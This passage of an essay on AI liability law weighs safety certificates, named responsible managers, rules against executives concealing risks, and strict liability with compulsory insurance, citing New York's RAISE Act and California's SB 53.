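A safety certificate would work best if it covered facts, such as which tests the company ran, the results and which warnings remain unresolved, because nobody can honestly certify that a large AI model is safe. Executives who certify financial accounts often ask their subordinates to sign for their own departments first. In an AI company, this would bring information up to the chief executive, but it could also shift blame onto a test engineer.

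The parliamentary commission behind the British regime argued for naming a responsible manager because "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". But a company could name a head of safety who has no power to delay a launch, and who would then be one of Htin's liability sponges. To prevent this, the law would have to require that the named manager can stop a release, or else make the chief executive the named manager. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance but attached no personal penalty to the role.

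A rule against concealment is the easiest to defend as fair, because it punishes executives who knew the facts and chose to hide them. Prosecutors are good at proving this kind of deception, as the fraud cases over exaggerated AI products show. SB 53 already forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks, so California could extend that ban to the executives who make or approve such statements. On its own, the rule would encourage executives to avoid learning the facts, a version of Hasnas's worry that harsh liability leads executives to hide offences. Also requiring companies to run certain tests and show the results to the chief executive would remove much of that incentive.

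Strict liability with compulsory insurance helps victims most, because they would not have to prove that anyone was careless. It can also encourage safety without anyone being found at fault. Suppose an insurer charges the heater company $5 million a year, but only $1 million if it tests every model in cold houses. If the tests cost $2 million, the company saves $2 million by running them. Htin points out that insurers also collect data on accidents, which helps them notice faults that individual firms miss or hide. The scheme depends on insurers being willing to sell the cover, and some are already excluding AI. No insurer could cover the worst disasters in full. Given Petrin's doubts about a general rule, legislators might limit the scheme to products that can physically injure people.

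A sensible law could combine strict liability for the company with punishment for executives who conceal what they know. Under such a law, if someone died after thorough testing had found no problem, the victim's family would receive money and nobody would go to prison. Danaher is probably right that many people would find this hard to accept. But a chief executive who had paid for good tests, read the results and disclosed them would have done what the law can reasonably require, and imprisoning that person would create the kind of liability sink that Lawton and colleagues warned about.
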